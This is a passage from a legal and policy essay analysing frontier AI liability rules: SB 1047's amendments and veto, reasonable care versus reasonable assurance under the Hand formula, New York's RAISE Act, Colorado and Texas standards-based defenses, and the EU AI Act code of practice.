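The Chamber said that developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, would have to build in a shutdown capability and could be liable for uses they had no way to control. The June 5 draft limited the shutdown duty to copies in the custody of the developer or of a computing cluster's operator. Under that draft, a model also no longer counted as derived from the original once someone had fine-tuned it with more than a quarter of the original computing power. An exemption would have removed the shutdown duty altogether, but to qualify, the developer had to assume that users would strip out the safeguards. An open model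 had to be incapable of serious help with a weapon, not just trained to refuse such requests. The same condition applied to closed models, but the developer of a closed model that failed to meet it could still monitor users and block some of them.

Supporters replied that the exemption would have helped most of the companies that feared the bill. Mowshowitz argued that a developer whose model was less capable than one already known to be harmless would only have had to point this out, without repeating the leading company's tests. That would have worked only if a leading company had obtained an exemption and the sector had agreed on benchmarks. Under the June draft, the division had until July 2026 to issue guidance on those benchmarks.

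### Deletion and the $100 million threshold

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the exemption, and later versions of the bill did not contain it. The committee found it confusing to ask developers to assess a model before it existed, and quoted the Chamber's catch-22 argument in support. It also reasoned that, because the bill treated models above a certain computing threshold as inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. Every developer of a covered model would now have to set up a governance program and assess the model's risks. From 2028, it would also have to obtain a certificate from an accredited outside auditor.

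The Assembly committee could have met the complaint about timing by removing only the determination before training and keeping the exemption for models that passed tests afterwards. Its other reason for abolishing the exemption conflicted with Wiener's explanation of the threshold, which the Senate committee had quoted in April. Wiener had said that developers should start testing at 10²⁶ operations because without tests nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities. On that view, it made sense to exempt models that passed the tests. The Assembly committee acknowledged that models of this size might turn out to be "completely harmless", and proposed to deal with this by letting the Frontier Model Division adjust the computing threshold from 2027.

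By then, universities and small companies no longer needed the exemption, because the June 5 draft did not apply to them. It covered a model only if training used more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also dropped the alternative test based on similar performance. Mowshowitz expected these changes to have little practical effect at first, since larger companies would soon spend far more than $100 million and anyone spending less could have claimed the exemption anyway.

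But a model's training cost is a poor measure of its danger. Mowshowitz cited a rough estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in early 2024. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and if prices halve, it buys about 2.9 × 10²⁶. So the most capable model not covered by the bill would have become more powerful every year, even without better training methods, and its developer would not have had to test it or certify anything.

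The threshold also did not exempt expensive models that proved harmless. Mowshowitz had praised the deleted exemption for sparing developers whose models were not dangerous. Without it, a company that spent $150 million on a model well behind the frontier would have had to write a protocol, certify its compliance and pay for audits. These steps would have added little to safety if tests had already ruled out hazardous capabilities, and the company would have had less reason to develop tests that could rule them out. But a company that wrongly believed its model harmless would still have had security and a shutdown capability in place when it discovered the mistake. How much the deletion improved safety therefore depends on how often developers would have misjudged their models.

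### The veto

The California Legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, after amending it to require reasonable care instead of reasonable assurance. The enrolled text did not include a Frontier Model Division, and developers would have sent statements of compliance to the attorney general. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers would have faced civil penalties under the amended bill only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A court could still have ordered a developer to reduce an unreasonable risk before any harm occurred.

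Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, he called for regulation based on empirical analysis and objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. A year later, he signed the bill's narrower successor, SB 53.

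The February draft partly addressed both objections. It covered cheaper models if they performed as well as the largest ones, and it exempted large models that developers could show to be harmless. Legislators removed both provisions in June, partly to satisfy industry complaints.

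## Reasonable care in place of reasonable assurance

After legislators removed the limited duty exemption from SB 1047, the words "reasonable assurance" remained elsewhere in the bill, including in the rules on safety protocols. On August 15, 2024, Senator Wiener replaced them throughout with "reasonable care". Both phrases define the developer's duty rather than create a defense. A developer that meets the duty has broken no law, and the attorney general must prove that it failed to do so. A lenient definition of the duty can therefore protect a developer as well as a separate defense would, without requiring the developer to prove anything.

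### Being sure and being careful

Under a reasonable assurance standard, a court considers how confident the developer can justifiably be that its model will not cause the harm. Under a reasonable care standard, it considers whether the developer took the precautions a sensible developer would take, given the likelihood and size of the harm and the cost of avoiding it. The two standards usually give the same answer, because careful testing tends to produce confidence, but they differ when the best available tests are inconclusive.

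Suppose the developer in the earlier example completes all three checks for biological misuse. The model does well on the written test, the virologists disagree about whether its answers would help a novice, and the volunteers plan slightly better with the model than without it, though the difference could be due to chance. The developer adds every safeguard the experts recommend, and nobody can suggest another test worth running, but the developer still cannot say with confidence that the model is safe. A reasonable assurance standard would require it to withhold the model until someone invents a better test or safeguard, while a reasonable care standard would allow it to release the model if a sensible developer in its position would do so.

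That condition matters because withholding a model is itself a precaution, one that a sensible developer would sometimes take. But under a reasonable care standard, the court would weigh the remaining doubt against what the developer and the public lose by waiting, while under the assurance test it would consider only the doubt.

The care test is sometimes stricter. A developer with excellent evidence that its model is harmless has reasonable assurance, but it may still have been careless if it left out a $50,000 filter that would have removed most of the small remaining risk.

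The change of wording mainly affects who bears the consequences when a model's risks are not understood. Under the assurance standard, the developer bears them, since it cannot release a model that nobody understands well enough, and this gives it a strong reason to invent better tests. The care standard leaves the public to bear the risks that no sensible developer could have discovered. Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, defended the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on the ground that models can behave in unexpected ways and developers cannot foresee every harm. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Guide to SB 1047*, counted the new wording among the compromises and called it "a more relaxed standard".

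### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to make reasonable care precise comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the burden of adequate precautions (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the resulting loss (L). The owner was careless if

B < P × L

When a court applies the formula to a single precaution, P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. The formula then matches the economists' rule for the best level of care.

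The volunteer trial that the developer skipped in the original example would have cost $4 million, including the cost of delaying the release. A catastrophe would cause $10 billion in harm, so skipping the trial was careless if the trial would have lowered the chance of a catastrophe by more than 1 in 2,500. The attorney general's expert testifies that it would have lowered the chance by 1 in 1,000, preventing $10 million of expected harm, which makes the developer careless. The developer's expert puts the reduction at 1 in 10,000. The expected benefit is then only $1 million, and skipping the trial was reasonable.

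Nobody has the data to decide between the experts. A record of 30 comparable releases without a catastrophe would be about 97 percent likely if each release carried a risk of 1 in 1,000, and 99.7 percent likely if the risk were 1 in 10,000, so it would barely help to decide between the two estimates. The size of the loss is also open to dispute. If the worst case is a pandemic that does $1 trillion in harm, the trial is worth its cost even if it lowers the risk by only 1 in 250,000.

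The result also depends on how the judge handles the disagreement. Suppose she thinks the attorney general's expert has a 40 percent chance of being right. If she averages the two estimates, the trial would have prevented $4.6 million of expected harm, so the developer was careless. If she instead requires the attorney general to prove the probability, the developer wins, because the attorney general's figure is more likely wrong than right. Averaging fits the formula better, because the developer had to decide under the same uncertainty and should have taken both possibilities seriously. But a judge used to deciding which witness to believe might well require proof instead. The burden of proof can therefore protect the developer more than any evidence of its care when the probability is tiny and disputed.

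Courts rarely put numbers into the formula, and judges usually tell jurors only to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. This avoids false precision, but it doesn't help a developer predict the verdict.

### The amendments of August 15, 2024

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that went to Governor Newsom applied the new standard at several points. A developer had to write a safety protocol whose measures, if successful, would fulfill its duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause such harm and take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards.

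To guide courts, the amendments listed four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models
- the quality and rigor with which the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks

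None of these factors required a court to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. A judge can tell whether a company ran its tests much more easily than whether that probability was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The drawback is that the factors favored a developer with a thorough process, even if the process left a serious danger in place. But they were only evidence that a court could weigh and gave no developer a safe harbor, so the attorney general could still argue that a well-documented release was careless.

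The bill's reporting rules kept part of the assurance test. They required a senior officer to assess, in a yearly statement to the attorney general, the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent a critical harm. A developer with inconclusive tests would have had to admit its doubts, and the attorney general could have used that admission in court.

The bill also kept its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the ban did not mention care. The bill applied the four factors only to whether a developer had exercised reasonable care. The attorney general could therefore have argued that a model was too dangerous to release however careful its developer had been. The developer would have replied that a risk is unreasonable only if a sensible person would not take it, which makes the question one of reasonable care again. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section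 Summary* supports the developer's reading, since it defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. That definition is close to circular, so a court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable.

The August amendments also limited the main civil penalty to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Calvin wrote that this change answered fears of "premature enforcement". The caps remained at 10 and 30 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training. The harm did not have to be catastrophic, so a careless release that damaged a single company's computers could have led to a penalty. But in the invented case, where the developer skipped a test and nobody was hurt, the attorney general would have had to show an imminent threat. A small, constant chance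 that someone would use the model to build a weapon probably would not have qualified.

She could still have asked for an injunction. According to Calvin, California courts grant one only against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury, a standard he called high but attainable. The amendments also removed express references to shutting down or deleting a model, although a judge could still order whatever relief seemed appropriate.

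Mowshowitz reports that many of the last amendments followed suggestions from Anthropic, which had offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. A company subject to the duty therefore helped choose the standard by which courts would judge it, though this does not show that the changes were bad.

### What the bill would have added to negligence law

Negligence law already requires everyone to take reasonable care and to pay for foreseeable harm caused by failing to do so. The *Section-By-Section Summary* cites this to reassure developers that they would face no unfamiliar obligation and would get "more clarity" than existing law provides. Because this duty already exists, one could also object that the bill was redundant. If a carelessly released model killed hundreds of people, the victims could sue without SB 1047, and Mowshowitz expects that they would probably win, perhaps with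 punitive damages.

The new penalty would have added little in such a case. For a model that used $200 million of computing power, the penalty for a first violation would have been at most $20 million. The bill counted damage from cyberattacks as critical harm only if it reached $500 million, so the damages would have far exceeded the penalty. If the damages had already bankrupted the company, it could not have paid the penalty either.

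A negligence claim requires an injury, whereas SB 1047 would have let the attorney general go to court before anyone was hurt. The bill would also have given her evidence to use, because developers had to publish redacted protocols and outside audit reports, and keep records of their tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. Mowshowitz regards this transparency as the bill's main contribution. Outsiders could have noticed a bad plan, warned the developer, and pressed the attorney general to act if the developer refused to change it.

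This reply is right about injunctions, but the August amendments weakened it. An injunction stops a developer's carelessness without penalizing it, so a developer could skimp on precautions until someone objected. The state could have imposed a penalty before harm occurred only if the threat was imminent. Most of the risks that worry the bill's supporters are severe but not imminent, so before any harm the state could have ordered a developer to take more care with them but could not have fined it for carelessness.

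### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

New York's legislature tried to keep the financial penalty that California had narrowed. Its *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025 and prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The act defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from a model's criminal conduct without meaningful human intervention. A first violation could cost a developer up to $10 million and later ones up to $30 million, whether or not anyone was harmed, and the attorney general could also seek an injunction.

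The text listed no factors for judging the risk and contained no defense for a developer that had been careful. However, its definition of critical harm limited a developer's responsibility when another person used a model to cause harm. The developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The bill as introduced in March 2025 required only that the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely.

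The new conditions could have greatly narrowed the ban. A terrorist attack with a probability of 1 in 1,000 may justify expensive precautions under the Hand formula, but it is hardly a probable consequence of releasing a model. A developer could also have argued that harm did not count as preventable if no safeguard could make its model safe. But courts sometimes read "probable consequence" loosely, and a judge might have treated restricted access as a security measure that the developer should have used. Even so, this clause, which looked like a technical rule on causation, would have given developers their best argument.

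Courts will never interpret the RAISE Act's original wording. Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) that in December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with language almost identical to California's SB 53. New York governors can negotiate such changes after a bill has passed. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, pointed out that the replacement required developers to publish their test results but let them release a model that had failed those tests.

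Hochul signed the June text on December 19, after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That criticism fairly describes the ban on unreasonable risk, which included no factors for applying it. Hochul could have met the objection by adding factors like California's, but the rewrite removed the ban instead.

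The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, won some concessions. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents (California allows 15 days), more detailed safety plans, and a new oversight office with broader powers than California's. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

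| | Text passed in June 2025 | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Developers covered | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
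| Injunctions | Expressly available | Not mentioned |

The amended law's opening findings declare that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but no later section requires such care (New York State Legislature, 2026). A large developer has to publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and report the results of its risk assessments. If it completes every test, finds a serious danger and releases the model anyway, it violates the law only if its own framework prohibited the release or if it misleads the public about what it found. Under the June text, the attorney general could have sought $10 million and an order against the release.

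It is clearer who wanted the change than why Hochul made it. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) names NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, which had lobbied against the bill in the legislature and lost. The network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements before Hochul's deadline, according to the San Francisco Public Press. David Dayen of *The American Prospect* reported that the investor Ron Conway, an opponent of the bill, and the trade association Tech:NYC had held fundraisers for Hochul. Supporters of the bill also held one, which raised nearly $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations had no effect on government decisions.

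Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach and that he felt heavy pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations. Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed the result as a step towards consistent rules across states. Consistent rules help companies that operate in both states, but that doesn't explain why New York chose the weaker rule, since a developer that met New York's original standard could have met California's with little extra work.

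The state is now preparing to enforce what remains. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, 2026 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Hochul has since said that AI regulation will be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*, 2026). In September she had raised the possibility of requiring a "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). This requirement would add a specific precaution without restoring the general duty.

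### When every developer may be doing too little

SB 1047's third factor, a comparison with rival developers' protocols, would have given courts firmer evidence than a disputed probability. Protocols are public, so a judge can see that one company tests for four weeks and another for one. If a company omits a precaution that its competitors take, their use of it shows that it is affordable.

The comparison is much less informative about a company that matches its competitors. In the earlier economic example, the best level of spending on care was 30. If five developers each spend 10, all of them have "comparable" protocols, and each can cite the other four. All five also have the same reason to spend too little, because they are racing one another to release models. The bill would not have required courts to accept common practice as proof of care, but a judge without a better standard may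 give it great weight.

A comparison can also push standards up. If one of the five raises its spending to 15, it becomes superior and the other four become inferior, which exposes them in court. But it is doubtful that any company would do this, because it would pay for the extra care itself and gain an advantage only on a factor that was not conclusive. Its competitors could also use the published protocols to work out the least they needed to do to keep up.

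The most defensible rule would count it strongly against a company to fall below the practice of other developers, but give it little credit for matching them. To decide whether the whole group was careless, a court would look at precautions that independent researchers or government bodies had shown to work, even if no developer had adopted them. SB 1047 partly did this by requiring developers to consider guidance from NIST and other standard-setting organizations, but they could still reject it. New York's amended law relies more heavily on industry practice. Its findings describe the frameworks that leading developers had adopted voluntarily as "an industry best practice", and a company's framework must explain how it incorporates "industry consensus best practices".

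A court can't judge a developer well ahead of the rest by comparing it with others, since no one else has a comparably powerful model. The court would then have to use something like the Hand formula, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of the harm it would prevent. It would have less evidence about the probability of harm for this model than for any other, even though this model might do the most harm.

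## Following recognized standards

When competitors' practice is a poor guide and nobody can measure the probability of harm, a court could instead ask whether the developer followed a recognized technical standard. Several AI laws already name a document written by another body and attach a legal benefit to following it. This gives companies detailed instructions without requiring legislators to become experts on testing.

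Two such documents matter most in U.S. law. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organization that builds or uses AI. The framework has four parts: governing (assigning responsibility for risks), mapping (identifying what could go wrong), measuring (testing and tracking the risks) and managing (deciding what to do about them). Two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It covers the policies, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews that a company working with AI should have. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, but NIST offers no certificate for its framework.

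### Colorado's presumption and defense

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) gave both documents a limited role. It required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care.

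A developer earned a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care by meeting the act's documentation and disclosure duties, along with any rules the attorney general made. It had to tell its customers what kinds of data it had used, what limitations the system had and how it had tested for discrimination. If it found that the system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Following NIST's framework did not earn a developer this presumption, but it could help a company that used such a system, which needed a risk management program that was reasonable in light of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

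The drafting was circular. To get the presumption of reasonable care, a developer had to comply with the whole section, including its first sentence, which imposed the duty of reasonable care. Under a literal reading, the developer had to prove it had used reasonable care before a court would presume that it had. Legislators presumably meant to require compliance only with the documentation duties, and the attorney general could have clarified this by rule.

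The standards mattered more to the act's affirmative defense, which was for companies that had already violated the act. A company had to discover and cure the violation as a result of user feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance" with the latest versions of both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. It could substitute another recognized framework that was at least as strict as the act, or one the attorney general had designated. The company bore the burden of proof, and the defense applied only in actions brought by the attorney general, so people with claims under other laws could still sue.

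Following the standards was therefore never enough by itself. If a legislature copied this defense into a law on catastrophic risk, the developer that skipped the volunteer trial in the earlier example would lose, however well it had followed NIST's framework, because it had neither found the omission itself nor completed the trial. If its own review had caught the omission and it had then run the trial, the outcome would depend on whether it had followed the standards.

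No court ever applied the defense. The act's starting date was postponed from February to June 30, 2026, and on April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law contains no general duty of reasonable care, no presumption and no defense based on NIST or ISO standards. It also provides that complying with it is no defense to violating any other law. Critics of the original act objected to its broad scope, its burdens on business and uncertainty about how to comply (Byte Back, 2026). None of these objections was to the defense itself, but the complaint about uncertainty suggests that the defense had not reassured companies much.

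### An ambiguous clause in Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149), in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits developing or using AI systems for certain purposes, such as deliberately encouraging people to harm themselves or intentionally discriminating against a protected group. It also creates a presumption that the defendant used reasonable care, and the defendant doesn't have to do anything to qualify for it. But the presumption has almost nothing to apply to, because nothing in the chapter requires reasonable care and most of the prohibitions depend on intent.

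The act's defense is more useful. A defendant is not liable if it discovers its violation through feedback, testing, following state guidelines or an internal review. The clause on internal review refers to a defendant that "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to the framework, or with another recognized framework. DLA Piper (2025) presents substantial compliance as a separate safe harbor, but Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats it as a condition that applies only when the company found the violation through its own review.

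The second reading fits the text better, because every item in the list completes the phrase "discovers a violation of this chapter through". It also avoids a strange result of DLA Piper's reading, under which a company that deliberately built a chatbot to encourage suicide could escape liability by keeping good risk management records. On either reading, Texas requires less than Colorado did. The defense doesn't expressly require the company to fix what it found, although a separate provision gives violators 60 days to do so before the state can sue. Texas also sets no minimum strictness for the alternative frameworks, so a company could choose the easiest one a court would recognize.

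### Standards and the code of practice in the EU

The European Union's AI Act gives the most protection to companies that follow harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Under *Article 40*, regulators must presume that a system or model meets the law's requirements if it conforms to such a standard. But the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". If a standard omits cyber risks, a developer that follows it gets no presumption on cyber risks. This limit largely avoids the danger that developers could skip a test without penalty because a safe harbor's conditions omit it.

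The standards under preparation are mainly for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Developers of general-purpose models rely instead on a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about 1,000 participants. Its safety and security chapter commits developers of the most capable models to assess and limit the risks of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act let a developer rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonized standard is available. A developer that does not follow the code must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

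Relying on the code gives a developer less protection than a presumption of conformity would. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, clarified this in its preamble, which describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and granting no such presumption. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a binding act, leaving it to publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. A developer that has signed the code therefore has a recognized way of arguing that it complied, but the Commission's AI Office can still find that it broke the law.

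The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times SB 53's cap for a single violation. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model.

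Article 101 of the AI Act requires the Commission to consider commitments made under the code when it sets a fine, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat them as a possible mitigating factor. This is the smaller penalty for good conduct described earlier. Signing could also hurt a company that then skipped the tests it promised, since it could hardly claim it didn't know what it was supposed to do.

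For now, the main practical benefit of signing the code may be a smoother relationship with the regulator. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if those discussions fail. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that most of the relevant developers have signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures going far beyond the AI Act, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta still has to comply with the law, and it must persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate.

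| Rule | Effect of following the standard | Main risks covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | One element of an affirmative defense | Algorithmic discrimination | Repealed before it took effect |
| Texas HB 149 | Condition for a defense after an internal review | Mostly intentional harms, including discrimination and encouraging self-harm | In force |
| EU harmonized standards for high-risk systems | Presumption of conformity | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Duties begin in December 2027 and August 2028 |
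| EU code of practice | A way to demonstrate compliance, and possibly a lower fine | Includes catastrophic risks from the most capable models | In use, with enforcement since August 2026 |

Of the four, only the EU code directly addresses catastrophic risk from frontier models. Texas's ban on systems that encourage people to harm others could cover a model that incited a biological attack, but only if the developer intended this. CSIS concludes that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and a wider range of harms than any current U.S. state law. The Colorado and Texas defenses matter to frontier developers mainly because other legislatures might copy their wording. The Illinois bill SB 3444 instead draws on the EU code for a defense against claims for damages.

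### Industry custom and regulatory compliance in court

U.S. courts considered how much weight to give industry practice long before these statutes were written. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast met a storm, and two of the barges sank. With working radios, the tugs would have received weather warnings in time to seek shelter, but most tug companies did not supply radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner responsible. He wrote that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

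A written standard is better evidence than habit, because its writers have at least considered the risks, but the same principle applies. If every frontier developer followed ISO/IEC 42001 and none ran volunteer trials, an injured person could still argue that such trials were affordable and known to work. That argument was easy to make about the radios, which were already on sale and plainly useful. It is much harder to show that a whole industry was careless for not inventing a new test.

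Courts treat compliance with government regulations in much the same way. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of the common law that judges often follow, a defendant that obeyed every regulation can still be found negligent if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. Regulations usually set a minimum, and an agency may have written them before anyone knew about the danger.

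Congress can change this rule, and the Supreme Court's decisions on medical devices suggest when a stronger defense makes sense. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker component that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared because it was substantially equivalent to an older product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it barred most claims over a catheter because the agency had reviewed the safety of that particular device. The Court was interpreting a federal statute on devices, so neither case governs AI. But the distinction is sensible, because a court has some reason not to re-examine a product's dangers after a regulator has examined them, and much less reason if only the company's procedures were checked.

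### Can a dangerous model meet a process standard?

The main objection to defenses based on NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 is that both are process standards. They prescribe procedures for dealing with risk, not a level of safety, so a company could follow the procedures and still release a dangerous model.

The developer in the earlier example could do this fairly easily. It would appoint a safety officer, list biological misuse as a risk and choose the written test as its measure. It would then record why it will not run the volunteer trial and that it accepts the remaining risk. NIST's framework allows each of these steps, since it calls for organizations to document the risks they do not measure. It also calls for them to show that the remaining risk is within their tolerance, but the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so the developer can choose its own. The developer's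 paperwork would be in order even if the model could coach a novice through making a weapon.

NIST's framework advises organizations to stop developing and deploying a system when catastrophic risks are present. A judge could make this a condition of the defense and deny the defense to a developer that didn't stop. But the judge would then have to decide how dangerous the model was, which the standard was supposed to make unnecessary. The Generative AI Profile is more specific and lists help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons among its 12 risks. It suggests many ways to test for and reduce such risks, but it doesn't specify a test result at which a developer should hold a model back.

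In *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (2024), Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, makes a similar criticism of software standards in general. He argues that NIST's software frameworks lack the measurable benchmarks that people expect from a standard. For example, an inspector can put a fire door in a furnace and time how long it lasts. An inspector can also check that a software company has a testing program, but the framework doesn't define how much testing is enough. A law that rewards compliance with such a framework therefore leaves the hardest part of the standard of care undefined, and companies will define it in their own favor.

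Defenders of process standards can reply that there is no agreed way to measure the safety of a frontier model, so lawmakers have nothing better to require. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer developed the general argument in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). If companies are much alike, a government can prescribe specific equipment. If it can measure results, it can set a target and let companies decide how to meet it. Where it can do neither, it may do better to require companies to plan for the risks they understand best. Frontier AI fits the last case fairly well. A law requiring a certain score on one test of biological knowledge, for example, would encourage developers to train their models to that test, which might be the wrong one.

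A required process also has some direct value because it identifies developers that never considered biological misuse and creates records that others can use. In the example, the developer's note explaining why it skipped the volunteer trial might be the attorney general's best evidence that the developer knew the trial was worth considering.

Choi's earlier article *Software as a Profession* (2020) gives this reply some support. It argues that courts should judge software developers as they judge doctors, by the customary care of competent professionals, because even good practice cannot guarantee a good result. This would give custom more weight than Hand gave it in *The T.J. Hooper*. But medical custom comes from many thousands of independent practitioners with long experience of which treatments work, whereas in frontier AI a few competing companies would set the custom for themselves.

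The lack of good measurements is a strong reason to require a careful process, but it does little to justify making that process a complete defense. If nobody can measure safety reliably, the people who write the standard cannot know that following it makes a model safe. A rebuttable presumption is better than a safe harbor here because it allows evidence that the model is dangerous. Colorado's defense was also easier to justify than the objection implies, because it required the company to find and fix the actual fault as well as follow the standards.

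### Who writes the standards, and how quickly they age

When a legislature gives legal force to an outside document, the people who write it gain power. National standards bodies nominate the experts who write ISO standards, and many of those experts work for the companies that will use them. Companies know the technology best, but each benefits if the standard requires little more than the company already does. Independent experts wrote the EU code, though model developers had their own workshops with the drafters.

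NIST is a government agency, which makes its work more independent of industry but exposes it to politics. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. Colorado's defense against discrimination charges depended on the "latest version" of that framework. If the act had taken effect, a federal revision could have changed the conditions of the defense without a vote by the Colorado legislature.

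A statute that names a fixed version avoids this problem, but the version will soon be out of date. NIST published its framework about seven weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, and laws on far more capable systems now use it as a reference point. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, so the first scheduled review of ISO/IEC 42001 is due around 2028. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also covers a company's management system, not its products, so it can remain valid when the company releases a model much more dangerous than any it had at the time of the audit.

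Standards can also arrive late. In 2023, the European Commission asked for harmonized standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline. Companies needed the standards to comply efficiently, and the European Union cited the delay when it postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Those for systems used in areas such as hiring and lending now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. The AI Act does let the Commission write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption as harmonized standards (SpringLex, 2024). Drafters finished the code of practice in under a year, partly because it did not need the consensus of national standards bodies.

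Lawmakers can limit the harm from an outdated standard by letting the other side in a case challenge it. Texas does this for ordinary products under a 2003 statute. A court presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met the mandatory federal safety standards for the risk in question. The injured person can rebut the presumption by proving that the standards were inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. A similar rule for frontier AI would protect a developer that followed an adequate standard, but not one that relied on a written test after researchers had shown that such tests miss the danger.

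## Following the developer's own published safety protocol

Outside standards can arrive late and may not fit a new kind of model. Legislators can avoid both problems by letting each developer write its own safety protocol and penalizing it for breaking that protocol. California chose this design in SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act follows it. A developer knows its models better than a standards committee does and can revise its protocol as soon as it finds a new danger, but it also chooses the rules that a court will apply to it.

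### What SB 53 requires

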